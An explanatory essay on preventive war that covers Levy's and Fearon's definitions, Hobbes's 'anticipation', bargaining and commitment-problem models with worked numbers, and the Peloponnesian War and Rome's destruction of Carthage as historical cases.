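# Preventive war: eliminating a rival for safety when conquest does not pay

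## What is a preventive war, and how does it differ from a war for profit?

A preventive war is one that a side starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, when the rival is not about to attack. The side that starts it is normally the declining side, which expects its power to fall relative to that of its target, the rising side. The political scientist Jack Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later", and notes that historians have found it behind decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. It is an odd reason to fight because it does not depend on gaining anything. A government can expect to capture nothing worth having and to end the war poorer than it began, and still prefer war to waiting.

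Japan's attack on Russia in February 1904 is an example of a preventive war. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian railway, which would let it move and supply an army in East Asia. It was also enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base in northern China. But Russia was not about to attack. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) recounts that the Tsar and his advisers saw an Asian war as a costly diversion from the theatre they cared about. Few Japanese leaders above the junior ranks seem to have been highly confident of victory, but they had reason to think that their chances would only get worse.

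A pre-emptive attack is a first strike against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. In the three weeks before it, Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israeli aircraft then destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt would have attacked, but the Israeli case for striking was based on a danger expected within days, rather than over years as in the Japanese case.

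Levy distinguishes pre-emption from prevention by what the attacker wants. A government that pre-empts does not want a war, but thinks one is coming anyway and hopes to gain by striking first. Preventive war is started by a government that wants to fight now because it fears a war on worse terms later. Who fires first does not reliably show the motive, since a government with a preventive motive may prefer to provoke its rival and let the rival take the blame. On Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

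Levy also holds that in a preventive war the particular quarrel is secondary: "The primary issue is power." If two states fight over a province because both want it, handing it over ends the dispute. But such a concession may achieve nothing against a preventive attacker, because the attacker objects to what its rival will be able to do in ten years, about this province or anything else. Scott Silverstone, another political scientist, also distinguishes a conflict over concrete issues from a war that a state fights to stop its relative power from declining.

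### Gain, safety and reputation

The idea that safety alone can be a reason to attack goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes finds three principal causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people invade for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. A war for profit falls under competition, and a preventive war under diffidence.

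Hobbes's argument for the second heading starts from equality. No one is strong enough to be safe, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Anyone who plants, builds or owns something good must therefore expect others to take it, perhaps along with his life. Hobbes concludes that "there is no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation". By anticipation he means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to endanger oneself.

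Hobbes's argument needs only a few people who enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Others, he says, would happily live within modest bounds, but they would not last long if they only defended themselves while their rivals kept growing, so they have to expand as well. Their motive is entirely defensive, but to their neighbours their aggression looks the same as that of people who enjoy conquest.

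Hobbes's anticipation is broader than preventive war in the modern sense, because it requires only a rival that could do harm, not one that is getting stronger. Hobbes was also careful about extending the argument to states. He wrote that kings stand in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. But he added that they keep their subjects at work behind the frontier forts, so their rivalry does not lead to the misery of individuals living without a government.

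### Two columns

The economic effects of a war on the victor can be divided into two parts. The first is the value of everything the victor captures, minus the costs of war and occupation. The second is the future loss that the war avoids. Suppose a government expects to spend 40 billion on a war and to capture things worth 10 billion. The first part is minus 30 billion, a net economic loss. Suppose also that the rival, if left to grow, would cost this government 100 billion over the coming decades, and that the war has an even chance of ending the threat for good. The second part is then an expected gain of 50 billion.

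| | Captured minus spent | Future loss avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War for profit | 60 − 40 = +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Preventive war | 10 − 40 = −30 | half of 100 = +50 | +20 |

The two wars in the table are equally attractive. An observer who looked only at plunder and costs would call the second a mistake and wonder why an intelligent government chose it.

A declining state may have reason to fight a preventive war even if it does not expect its rival to attack. Fearon argues that such a state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Silverstone describes preventive logic in the more common way, as fighting now to avoid a later war that is bound to come, but Fearon's account seems more convincing. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled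 so much oil that Washington would have had to bargain with it on bad terms. On Fearon's reading, the war aimed to prevent that. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds another reason to fight, the cost of arming year after year to deter a rival. If that cost is higher than the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat, a state may prefer war.

The benefit of a preventive war is harder to verify than the soldiers and money spent on it, because it depends on a guess about what the rival would have done with power it never got. The rival might have stopped growing, found other enemies, or been content. Bismarck, whom Levy quotes, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Leaders must also guess how long the benefit will last, since a rival that can rebuild in a few years has only been delayed. Levy points out that leaders face the political consequences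 of a war they start now, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. That should make preventive wars rarer than a comparison of a state's expected gains and losses would suggest.

### Why fight at all, when a deal would be cheaper?

Fearon's paper is famous for showing that a positive total is not enough to explain a war. Wars are costly, and both sides know this beforehand, so they could agree in advance on something like the settlement that fighting would produce and keep the money.

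Fearon illustrates the point with two players dividing $100. They can agree on any split, or they can each pay $20 and fight, with an even chance of taking the whole amount. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player, which is half of $100 minus the $20. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful splits that both prefer to fighting.

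In general, let *p* be the chance that side A wins a war, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs, measured as shares of what is at stake. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs. In the example, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

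Powell reaches the same result another way. Fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what the sides are fighting over, so A, which wins with probability *p*, can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war. If B gives A exactly this much without a war, B keeps the rest, which is *d* more than it could expect from fighting. B therefore gains the full amount the war would have destroyed, however large the concession. As long as both sides know the odds and can rely on the deal, conceding enough to satisfy a dissatisfied rival is always better than fighting it.

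Unprofitable wars should be the easiest to avoid, which makes a war that captures nothing seem even stranger. Fearon's formula measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so when there is little to win, even a modest war has high relative costs and the bargaining range is wide.

### What gets in the way

Two sides may fight rather than split the prize partly because they do not know the odds. If each player in the $100 game feels certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split can give both that much. Something like this happened in 1904. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses but could not reveal it without spoiling its plan of attack, so the Russians continued to believe that Japan would not dare to fight.

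Uncertainty cannot be the only cause of war. If it were, better knowledge of Hitler's aims should have made peace easier in 1939. Powell points out that British leaders instead became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they grew more confident about what he wanted.

The most important explanation for preventive war is the commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. Suppose the players in the $100 example agree to an even split, but both know that one of them will soon be almost sure to win any fight. That player will then be able to demand nearly everything. It can promise not to, and may even mean it, but no court or police force will enforce the promise after power shifts. The declining side can foresee this while its chances of winning are still even. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*,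 a short teaching summary, describes the choice as one between a costly but advantageous war today and an efficient but disadvantageous peace tomorrow. Whether war is the better choice depends on the size of the shift, the cost of fighting and how much the declining side cares about the future.

The argument holds even if no one is greedy, mistaken or ill informed. In Fearon's version, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and both want to avoid the losses war would bring. His example is Russia before 1914, which might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans. Both governments could see that a stronger Russia would have strong reason to push harder there, so there was no point in proposing the promise.

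A first-strike advantage, the gain in the chance of winning that comes from attacking first, can lead to war more quickly. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and with no sheriff, neither can trust a truce. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins four times out of five, striking first is worth $60, and $100 can't be split so that both players get $60. Attacking for this reason is called pre-emption. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who reasoned that someone was bound to strike however the diplomacy went. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the bargaining range and leaves less room for other mistakes.

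The security dilemma is a looser idea, and people often use it to explain more than it can. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines it as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. Jervis thought the problem varies in severity. States are harder to destroy than Hobbes's individuals, and a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait and see. Sebastian Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic, arguing that great powers are always caught in it and almost invariably compete for the means to security. Even if he is right, states can compete without fighting. An arms race makes both sides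 poorer and more nervous, but as Fearon objects, it does not by itself explain why they cannot find a deal that both prefer to war.

### Motives that leaders claim

Governments seldom say that they are attacking a country for what it might become. They prefer to call such attacks "pre-emptive", partly because international lawyers attach great weight to whether an attack was imminent. In July 2026 Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called both of his country's recent attacks on Iran "proactive, preemptive strikes", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Katz Says Israel Could Launch a 'Pre-Emptive' Attack on Iran*. In the terms used here, a strike to keep a state from ever acquiring nuclear weapons is preventive, and Levy had listed Israel's debates about Iran's nuclear programme under that heading fifteen years earlier. The United States defended its own attack on Iran as self-defence in a letter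 to the UN Security Council. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, concluded that the letter fails to identify a legal basis for the attack.

Leaders can also claim a preventive motive for a war they want for other reasons, because fear persuades the public more easily than ambition does. Levy observes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a primary rationale for war in 1991 and especially in 2003, which leaves open how much those fears motivated the leaders themselves.

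For this reason, Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, one cause of war among several, rather than of preventive war as a type of war. He knows of no case in which the motive was sufficient on its own. When he calls a war preventive, he means that this motive was its primary cause. His earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, ties the strength of the motive to how fast leaders expect their military power to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, and how likely they think a later war is. Traces of these expectations appear in memoranda and staff estimates, which are better evidence than speeches.

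One test of whether a war was preventive is whether the government would still have attacked if it had expected the balance of power to stay the same. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a mixed case. The two countries had a genuine dispute over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan would have accepted a deal. Its cabinet chose war only after the governments had exchanged proposals during 1903 and the Tsar had made no real compromise. The Trans-Siberian Railway helps explain why Japan stopped negotiating.

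## Did fear of a rival cause the Peloponnesian War and the destruction of Carthage?

The Peloponnesian War, which Athens and Sparta fought from 431 to 404 BC, is the earliest war that writers regularly describe as preventive. The two cities had fought together against a Persian invasion in 480 BC. Over the following decades, Athens turned the naval league it led into an empire of tribute-paying cities around the Aegean Sea. Sparta, the stronger power on land, led a looser league in the Peloponnese, the peninsula of southern Greece. The two sides fought in the 450s, and in 446/5 BC they agreed to a thirty-year peace, which lasted about fourteen years.

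In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides sets out the complaints each side made against the other, then gives what he calls the "truest cause", which people talked about least. He says Athens's growing power frightened the Spartans and so forced the war. His judgement carries weight because he was an Athenian general who lived through the whole conflict, but his own account of how the war began is more complicated.

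### How the war began

In 433 BC Corcyra (now Corfu) was at war with Corinth, an important ally of Sparta, and asked Athens for an alliance. According to Thucydides, its envoys told the Athenians that war with Sparta was near, because the Spartans feared Athens and wanted to fight. They argued that Greece had only three navies that mattered, those of Athens, Corcyra and Corinth, and that Athens should secure Corcyra's before Corinth captured it. The Corinthians replied that the war was still uncertain. The Athenians agreed to a defensive alliance, partly because they had come to believe that war was inevitable. The alliance helped bring the war about, since Athenian ships were soon fighting Corinthian ones.

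When Sparta's allies came to complain in 432 BC, the Corinthians scolded the Spartans for waiting until an enemy had doubled in strength instead of crushing it early, and hinted that they might look for another protector. Their complaint is about as plain a statement of preventive logic as any ancient author offers, but the Corinthians also had a grievance of their own.

The Spartans then debated among themselves. Archidamus, one of their two kings, advised waiting because Athens had more money, ships and people than any other Greek city, and could import food by sea while a Spartan army burned its fields. Sparta had few ships and no treasury, and he feared that the Spartans would leave this war to their children. He wanted to send envoys, find allies with money and ships, including non-Greeks, and think again in two or three years. Sthenelaidas, one of the five magistrates called ephors,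 gave a much shorter speech. He said that Athens was wronging Sparta's allies and that Sparta must not betray them, and only briefly urged the assembly not to let Athens grow any greater. A large majority voted for war.

Thucydides writes that the Spartans were moved less by their allies' arguments than by their own fear, because they saw most of Greece already subject to Athens. He returns to the point after a long digression on the fifty years before the war, describing the Spartans as slow to fight and hampered by wars at home until Athens began to encroach on their league and they could bear it no longer.

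The political scientist David Welch thinks the speeches contradict this verdict. In *Why International Relations theorists should stop reading Thucydides* (2003), he points out that Archidamus could hardly have advised delay if Athens was pulling ahead, since waiting would only have worsened Sparta's position. Sthenelaidas sounds more outraged than afraid. Thucydides also doesn't report anyone telling him that fear was the real motive.

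The objection about Archidamus is weaker than it looks. He had a good plan for catching up, since Sparta did eventually win with a fleet that Persia paid for. But a state can expect to gain on its rival over three years and still expect to fall behind over thirty. His speech is evidence that Sparta had no need to hurry, not that nobody there was afraid. Welch's point about sources is harder to answer. Thucydides spent twenty years in exile, partly among Peloponnesians, so he could have asked them, but he doesn't say whether he did.

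### Does the Greek mean that war was inevitable?

Many English readers know Thucydides' "truest cause" sentence from Richard Crawley's Victorian translation, in which the growth of Athens and the alarm it caused "made war inevitable". In Thomas Hobbes's version, Athenian power "necessitated the war" by frightening the Spartans. In a 2013 Cambridge translation, the Athenians frightened the Spartans and "forced them into war".

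The verb in all three cases is *anankasai*, to compel. Thucydides leaves out its object, so the reader has to decide whom Athens compelled. If it was the Spartans, he is describing one side's motive, and the sentence closely fits the definition of preventive war. Noonan (1992), in *Thucydides 1.23.6*, prefers to supply "the Greeks" generally, so that the sentence would describe a situation that caught everyone. Noonan accepts the phrase "practical inevitability" for that situation. Once distrust had passed a certain point, the only alternative to war was to submit without a fight, which Greek cities did not consider an option.

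The historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix argued that compulsion in Thucydides leaves plenty of room for choice, and he endorsed a reading in which the Spartans acted from "fear of a worse alternative to war", as Low (2024) explains in *The Origins of the Peloponnesian War, the Origins of the Peloponnesian War*. Low agrees that the compulsion is partly in the mind of the person who feels it, but thinks de Ste. Croix went too far, because his reading nearly leaves out the Athenians, whose growth gave the Spartans a reason to feel trapped. Readers also have reason to be wary when a speaker in Thucydides pleads necessity, because Martin Ostwald, whose study of the word for compulsion Low discusses, found that speakers often do so when accused of injustice.

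One popular argument for the softer reading is wrong because it treats an infinitive verb as an optative, a mood that can make a statement hypothetical. The Strategist's *The Thucydides Trap … or a trap for young players* (2017) makes this mistake in criticizing the political scientist Graham Allison, who named his "Thucydides Trap" after this passage. The article's broader point, that people in Thucydides make decisions and could have made others, does not depend on the verb's form.

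The verb does not mean "made likely", so readers who take Thucydides to be talking about probabilities are adding that idea themselves. The most defensible reading is that the Spartans could have chosen peace but thought that peace with a stronger Athens would be worse than war. This is how a declining side reasons in a commitment problem. Thucydides also took the quarrels he had just listed seriously, and Heath (1986) argues in *Thucydides 1.23.5-6* that he presents them as causes too, since they could influence a decision to go to war.

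### Kagan's objection

Donald Kagan, a historian of the war, argued that Thucydides was wrong about the growth of Athenian power, on which his explanation rests. In the peace of 446/5 BC, Athens had given up its footholds in the Peloponnese and in neighbouring Megara. Kagan concluded that its power "did not grow between 445 and 435", as Ali Wyne reports in The Strategy Bridge's *Revisiting Thucydides’ Explanation of the Peloponnesian War* (2016). If it grew at all before the war, it did so after 435, through the quarrel over Corcyra. Kagan also thought that the Spartans were not unduly afraid of Athens until late in the crisis. Richard Ned Lebow, another sceptic, holds that they expected to win in a single battle and go home.

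On this view, allies' quarrels and bad judgement caused the war. Corinth wanted revenge on Corcyra and drew Sparta into the conflict. Athens thought a limited alliance would deter Corinth, but it did not. Reason's *War and Peace*, a review of Kagan's later work, reports his view that neither Athens nor Sparta was intent on war, and that honour, rather than material gain, often decides such matters.

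Defenders of Thucydides reply that Kagan chose a quiet decade. Thucydides was writing about Athens' growth since 479 BC, and the Spartans who voted for war faced an empire that already covered most of the Aegean. Even in the quiet decade, Athens crushed a revolt by Samos, one of its strongest allies, and founded a colony at Amphipolis, in a region rich in timber and silver. Defenders also argue that the alliance with Corcyra itself shifted the balance of power, because it joined two of the three large Greek navies and gave Corinth a reason to threaten to leave Sparta's league. Kagan's facts could then all be right, and Sparta's fear could have begun in 433 BC instead of building up for fifty years.

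Preventive motives depend on what leaders expect, not on what happened in the previous ten years. But if historians may guess at expectations that nobody recorded, almost any war could be called preventive.

Wyne suggests that Sparta's main fear was of the helots, a subject population whose labour it lived off and who outnumbered its citizens perhaps ten to one. When the helots rebelled after an earthquake in 464 BC, Athens sent troops to help put them down, but Sparta sent these troops home, apparently worried that democrats would encourage the rebels. Wyne argues that if Sparta had worried mainly about Athenian power, it would have invaded Attica, the territory of Athens, well before 431 BC. But a Spartan army did invade Attica in 446 BC, when Athens was busy with revolts, and then turned back. The helots still help to explain why Sparta was so nervous, because a state with an enemy at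 home has reason to fear a strong rival even if that rival has stopped growing.

The last negotiations are the best evidence against a purely preventive war. Athens offered arbitration, as the treaty required, and Sparta refused. A Spartan embassy then said war could be avoided if Athens lifted a ban on trade with Megara. If the Spartans meant it, they were willing to leave Athenian power almost untouched, which is odd if that power was their reason for fighting. They may not have meant it, since Thucydides says they were collecting pretexts. The Athenian leader Pericles too thought a bargain would not hold, and he refused because he expected Sparta to answer a small concession with a larger demand.

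Fear of Athens therefore seems to have been a cause of the war, but not a sufficient one. Sparta had lived with the Athenian empire for decades, and its fear led to a vote for war only after other cities quarrelled and an ally threatened to leave.

### What victory did for Sparta

The war lasted twenty-seven years. As Archidamus had predicted, Sparta's annual invasions of Attica failed to defeat Athens. In 425 BC the Athenians captured about 120 full Spartan citizens on the island of Sphacteria, and Sparta was alarmed enough to ask for peace. Sparta eventually won only with Persian money, and in exchange it accepted Persia's claim to the Greek cities of Asia Minor that Sparta had helped to free two generations earlier.

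In 404 BC Athens surrendered its empire, pulled down its main walls and kept only twelve warships. Corinth and Thebes wanted Sparta to destroy the city, but Sparta refused. Sparta collected tribute from former Athenian subjects for a few years, so it gained some money from the victory.

Defeating Athens did not make Sparta safe. Within ten years Sparta was at war with Corinth and Thebes, which had Athens as an ally and Persian money behind them. Athens rebuilt its walls. In 371 BC Thebes beat the Spartan army at Leuctra, killing about 400 of the 700 full citizens who fought there, and soon afterwards it freed the helots of Messenia, who had worked much of Sparta's best land. Sparta never recovered. The long war was not the only reason, since the number of full citizens had been falling for a century. But the Spartans had weakened the rival they feared most and then lost their position to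 a former ally, a possibility that estimates of the value of preventive war tend to leave out.

### The rival that Rome destroyed

Rome's third war against Carthage, from 149 to 146 BC, is a clearer case of a state eliminating a rival. It is also a stranger one, because Carthage, a trading city near modern Tunis, had stopped being Rome's equal fifty years before. In the second war, the Carthaginian general Hannibal spent some fifteen years in Italy and destroyed several Roman armies, but Rome won and imposed a treaty in 201 BC. Carthage kept its city, its laws and much of its land. It gave up its elephants and all but ten of its warships, and agreed to pay 10,000 talents of silver (about 260 tonnes) over fifty years. The treaty barred it from fighting wars outside Africa, and it needed Roman permission to fight one inside Africa.

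Some senators wanted harsher terms, but Appian reports in *The Punic Wars*, a Greek history written some three centuries later, that the majority sided with Scipio, the general who had beaten Hannibal. Appian suggests that Scipio may have thought it enough to end Carthage's supremacy, or may have wanted to leave a rival standing so that the Romans would not grow careless.

Carthage recovered quickly. Only ten years later it offered to pay off the rest of the silver at once, but Rome declined. Kosmos Society's *The Punic Wars Part III* describes how Carthage stayed out of Rome's wars in Spain, Gaul and Macedonia and grew rich. Its main trouble was Masinissa, king of neighbouring Numidia and an ally of Rome. He kept seizing Carthaginian land, and Carthage could not lawfully fight back. When it appealed to Rome, Roman arbitrators usually favoured him or left the dispute unresolved.

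Around 152 BC the senator Cato visited Carthage on one of these missions and came home alarmed by its wealth and weapons. From then on he is said to have ended every speech, whatever its subject, by demanding that Rome destroy the city. He once showed the Senate fresh figs and said they had been growing at Carthage three days earlier. Scipio Nasica, a relative of Hannibal's conqueror, argued that Carthage should survive. He thought that Rome lacked a just cause for war and that fear of an enemy kept Romans disciplined.

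Then Carthage lost patience with Masinissa, fought him without Rome's permission and lost its army. This gave the Roman leaders a pretext for war. According to Polybius, a Greek historian who knew them well, they had decided on war long before and were waiting for a pretext that foreigners would accept.

### The staged demands

The Carthaginians tried to avoid war by surrendering unconditionally. The Senate promised that they could keep their freedom, laws and land, but did not mention their city. In return, they had to send 300 children of leading families as hostages and obey whatever the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, ordered next. Polybius describes how the Romans shipped the hostages to Rome and shut them up in a dockyard, while the consuls landed in Africa with an army. Carthaginian envoys came to the Roman camp and said they would obey.

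The consuls demanded all of Carthage's weapons. According to ancient figures, the city handed over 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. The consuls announced their last demand only after they had received the weapons. The Carthaginians had to leave their city, which Rome would demolish, but could settle anywhere at least about ten miles from the sea.

They refused, closed the gates and started making new weapons. The siege took three years. In 146 BC a younger Scipio, Scipio Aemilianus, broke in, and his troops fought from house to house for days. He sold about 50,000 survivors into slavery and razed what the fire had left. The story that the Romans sowed the ground with salt is modern. Appian writes that Scipio wept as he watched the city burn and recited Homer's lines on the fall of Troy. When Polybius, who was with him, asked what he meant, Scipio admitted that he feared the same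 end for Rome.

### Fear, greed or ambition?

Greeks of the time disagreed about Rome's motives, and Polybius recorded four of their opinions in Book 36 of his history without clearly choosing among them. The first group thought Rome was wise to destroy Carthage, which had often fought it for supremacy and might do so again given the chance. The second saw a growing lust for domination, like that of Athens and Sparta before. They said Rome used to fight until its enemies agreed to obey, but had now wiped out the kingdom of Macedonia and then Carthage, which had done it no immediate wrong and had accepted all its terms. The third objected that Rome had acted deceitfully by revealing its demands one by one until Carthage could no longer hope for help. The fourth answered that Rome had broken no agreement, because a people who surrender unconditionally have authorised whatever comes next.

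Only the first group gives a preventive motive. But Carthage had just lost to Numidia and had far smaller reserves of men than Rome, so it is hard to see how it could have threatened Rome within a generation. Adrian Goldsworthy, a modern military historian whom Kosmos Society quotes, concludes that the Romans decided to destroy their old enemy and then deliberately provoked the war.

Rome also had plenty to gain. Carthage was rich and had excellent farmland, and an easy victory would bring a consul glory and his soldiers plunder. Recruits volunteered eagerly. Rome kept the territory as a province, so it probably did not suffer a net economic loss from the war, though we have no accounts to confirm this.

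But greed does not explain the final demand very well. If Rome wanted Carthage's wealth, it could have kept taxing a working port, as it had for fifty years. Instead, it offered to leave the people free and in possession of their land if they moved inland, which looks like an attempt to end their naval power. Moving would also have ruined their trade, which a jealous commercial rival might have wanted, but Rome then left the site of the port empty for about a century.

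Cato's fear was probably sincere. He had fought in the war against Hannibal as a young man, and many Roman families had lost someone in it. We can't tell from the evidence whether the whole Senate shared his fear or saw it as a respectable reason for a war that promised glory. Even if the war was preventive, the Senate was reacting less to any likely change in the balance of power than to the memory of how close Carthage had once come to defeating Rome.

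### What Carthage got for its weapons

The Carthaginians' decision to hand over their weapons was not unreasonable, though it looks foolish in hindsight. Suppose that they valued the survival of the city at 100, and that they had a 30 per cent chance of saving it by fighting with all their weapons but only a 10 per cent chance by fighting after giving them up. Let *q* be the chance that Rome would keep its word. Handing over the weapons is then worth 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which is more than 30 whenever *q* is above about 22 per cent. On these numbers, disarming could be the better choice even if they thought Rome would probably break its word.

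Each concession made it easier for Rome to break its promise. Power shifted because of the bargain itself, not because either side grew. Carthage could not prove that it would stay harmless as long as it was armed, and once it had disarmed it could not make Rome honour the terms. A later state in the same position, knowing what happened to Carthage, would have to set *q* lower. It might then fight while it still could, even against a stronger power that really wanted only its weapons.

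Still, Rome left Carthage standing for half a century after the city gave up its fleet in 201 BC. By attacking during those years, Rome would have risked losing the 200 talents of silver that Carthage paid it each year. The last payment fell due in 151 BC, two years before the war.

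## When is it rational to fight now rather than face a stronger rival later?

Archidamus wanted Sparta to wait two or three years before deciding on war, while the Corinthians thought it had already waited far too long. Fearon's model reduces this kind of disagreement to four numbers: the declining side's chance of winning now, its chance of winning later, the cost of a war, and the weight it gives to the future. The model leaves out most of the grievances of 432 BC and assumes both sides know all four numbers.

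### Building the model

Suppose two sides dispute something that yields benefits worth 1 every year, such as the revenue of a province. Later benefits count for less. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, next year's benefits are worth 0.9 today, and the following year's are worth 0.81. If the benefits continue forever, their total value today is 1/(1 − *d*), or 10.

If the declining side goes to war this year, it wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The declining side also suffers a one-time loss of *c* from the war. Fighting now is therefore worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

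If the declining side keeps the peace, its chance of winning falls to *q* next year and stays there. The rising side is still weak this year and wants to avoid an attack, so it has good reason to be generous. But the most it can concede this year is the province's entire revenue for the year, which is 1. Next year's revenue does not exist yet, so the rising side can only promise it.

By next year the rising side is stronger, and nobody can make it keep its promise. It will offer just enough to stop the other side from fighting, which is what a war would be worth to the other side at the new odds, *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If that number is negative, the declining side would rather have nothing than fight, so the rising side takes everything. These later benefits are a year away, so their value today is *d* times as large. The declining side therefore fights now if

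*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets.

If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 2, fighting now is worth 0.6/0.1 − 2 = 4. If the shift will cut the declining side's chance of winning to 0.3, a war next year would be worth 3 − 2 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms, so peace is worth at most 1.9. The declining side therefore attacks, even though the war costs it a fifth of everything at stake and it has a 40% chance of losing.

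If its chance of winning will fall only to 0.55, a war next year would be worth 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, or 3.15 today. Peace can then be worth as much as 4.15, slightly more than fighting now, so the peace holds. Fighting now becomes the better choice if the chance will fall below about 0.53, so a fall of seven percentage points is enough to cause a war.

A fall this small can justify such an expensive war because the cost of war also makes peace worse for the declining side. Next year the rising side will know that fighting would cost its opponent 2, and will offer that much less. In today's terms, this lowers the value of peace by 1.8, while the cost of fighting now lowers the value of war by 2, so the two nearly cancel out. If the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, a war would have to cost 5, half the value of the whole stream, before that side would give in.

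The same numbers apply if the declining side already holds the whole province and would capture nothing by winning.

### Who sets the terms?

In Fearon's version, the rising side makes every demand, so it gets everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell lets the declining side make the offers instead. The rising side can refuse any offer that is worse for it than war, so the declining side can keep at most the whole stream of benefits minus what a war would be worth to its rival.

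Suppose the rising side would also lose 2 by fighting. If the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.3, the rising side's chance is 0.7, and a war next year is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the rising side. That leaves 5 for the declining side, which is worth 4.5 today. With this year's 1, peace is worth up to 5.5 to the declining side, more than the 4 it can get by fighting now.

| Declining side's chance next year | Fight now | Best peace if the rising side sets the terms | Best peace if the declining side sets them |
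|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4 | 4.15 | 7.75 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 |

If the chance falls to 0.1, no deal that the rising side would later respect is as good as fighting now. Between about 0.13 and 0.53, whether there is war depends on who has the upper hand in bargaining. A government that expects to be the weaker side will probably doubt that it will still set the terms, so Fearon's assumption seems closer to what a frightened government would believe. But it is an assumption, and it makes war look much easier to start than Powell's does.

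### A bad peace

In the example where the chance falls to 0.3, the rising side never attacks. If the declining side waits, it receives all the benefits this year and a tenth of them every year after. Like Fearon, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev stresses that a declining side fears a bad peace like this as well as a later war. It would therefore have a reason to fight even if the rising side sincerely promised never to attack.

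The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself today to fight next year should its rival offer only a tenth of what is in dispute, the rival would have to offer more, and the declining side would not need to attack now. But next year, accepting a tenth will be as good as fighting at the new odds, so the declining side will have no reason to carry out the threat. Fearon also notes that the war happens partly because the two sides agree about how power is shifting. If the declining side did not expect to weaken, it would have no reason to attack now.

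### When there is nothing to capture

The case for attacking can be even simpler if the two sides are not dividing anything. Suppose an actor has assets worth *V* and wants only to keep them. If it waits, there is a chance *h* that a rival will grow strong enough to take or destroy them all. If it attacks now, it pays *C* and removes the threat with probability *p*, but loses everything if the attack fails. Waiting is worth (1 − *h*)*V* and attacking is worth *pV* − *C*, so it should attack if

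*h* > 1 − *p* + *C*/*V*

The right-hand side is the chance that the attack fails plus the cost of the attack as a share of what the actor owns. With *p* = 0.8, *C* = 15 and *V* = 100, it is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. At that level of danger, waiting and attacking are both worth 65. If the actor thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything by waiting, it should attack, even though winning would leave it 15 poorer.

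The American judge Richard Posner (2004), in *Posner [Chicago]: Preventive War Commentary* asked whether a country may ever strike first when the danger is remote. *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, quotes his answer, which compares costs and benefits. He imagines an adversary that has an even chance of attacking once it has finished arming, and assumes the attack would cost the victim 100. The expected loss is 50, so by this reasoning a strike that reliably removed the danger for less than 50 would be worth it. Crooked Timber dismissed the argument, suggesting that Posner's new blog was a hoax.

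*Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (Crooked Timber, 2004) offers a more serious reply, which is that such calculations always leave things out and tend to be too optimistic because surprises are usually unpleasant. The errors are greatest for the projects people understand least, and wars are among them. Small errors matter a good deal. If the attack in the example really has a 70 per cent chance of success and costs 25, the danger has to exceed 55 per cent, not 35, before attacking makes sense.

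The post also argues that the real alternative to war is to wait and see. Over a few months a threat will either get worse or fade, and an actor that waits may have to fight later on worse terms. Waiting can still be the better choice. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival is hostile, and that its intentions will be clear within a year. Attacking now is worth 65. Waiting is worth 100 if the rival turns out to be harmless. If it turns out to be hostile, the actor can still attack, and even if its chance of success has dropped from 80 to 30 per cent, that is worth 30 − 15 = 15. Waiting is therefore worth 60 + 6 = 66 on average, slightly more than attacking now. This works only if the rival's hostility becomes visible before it strikes.

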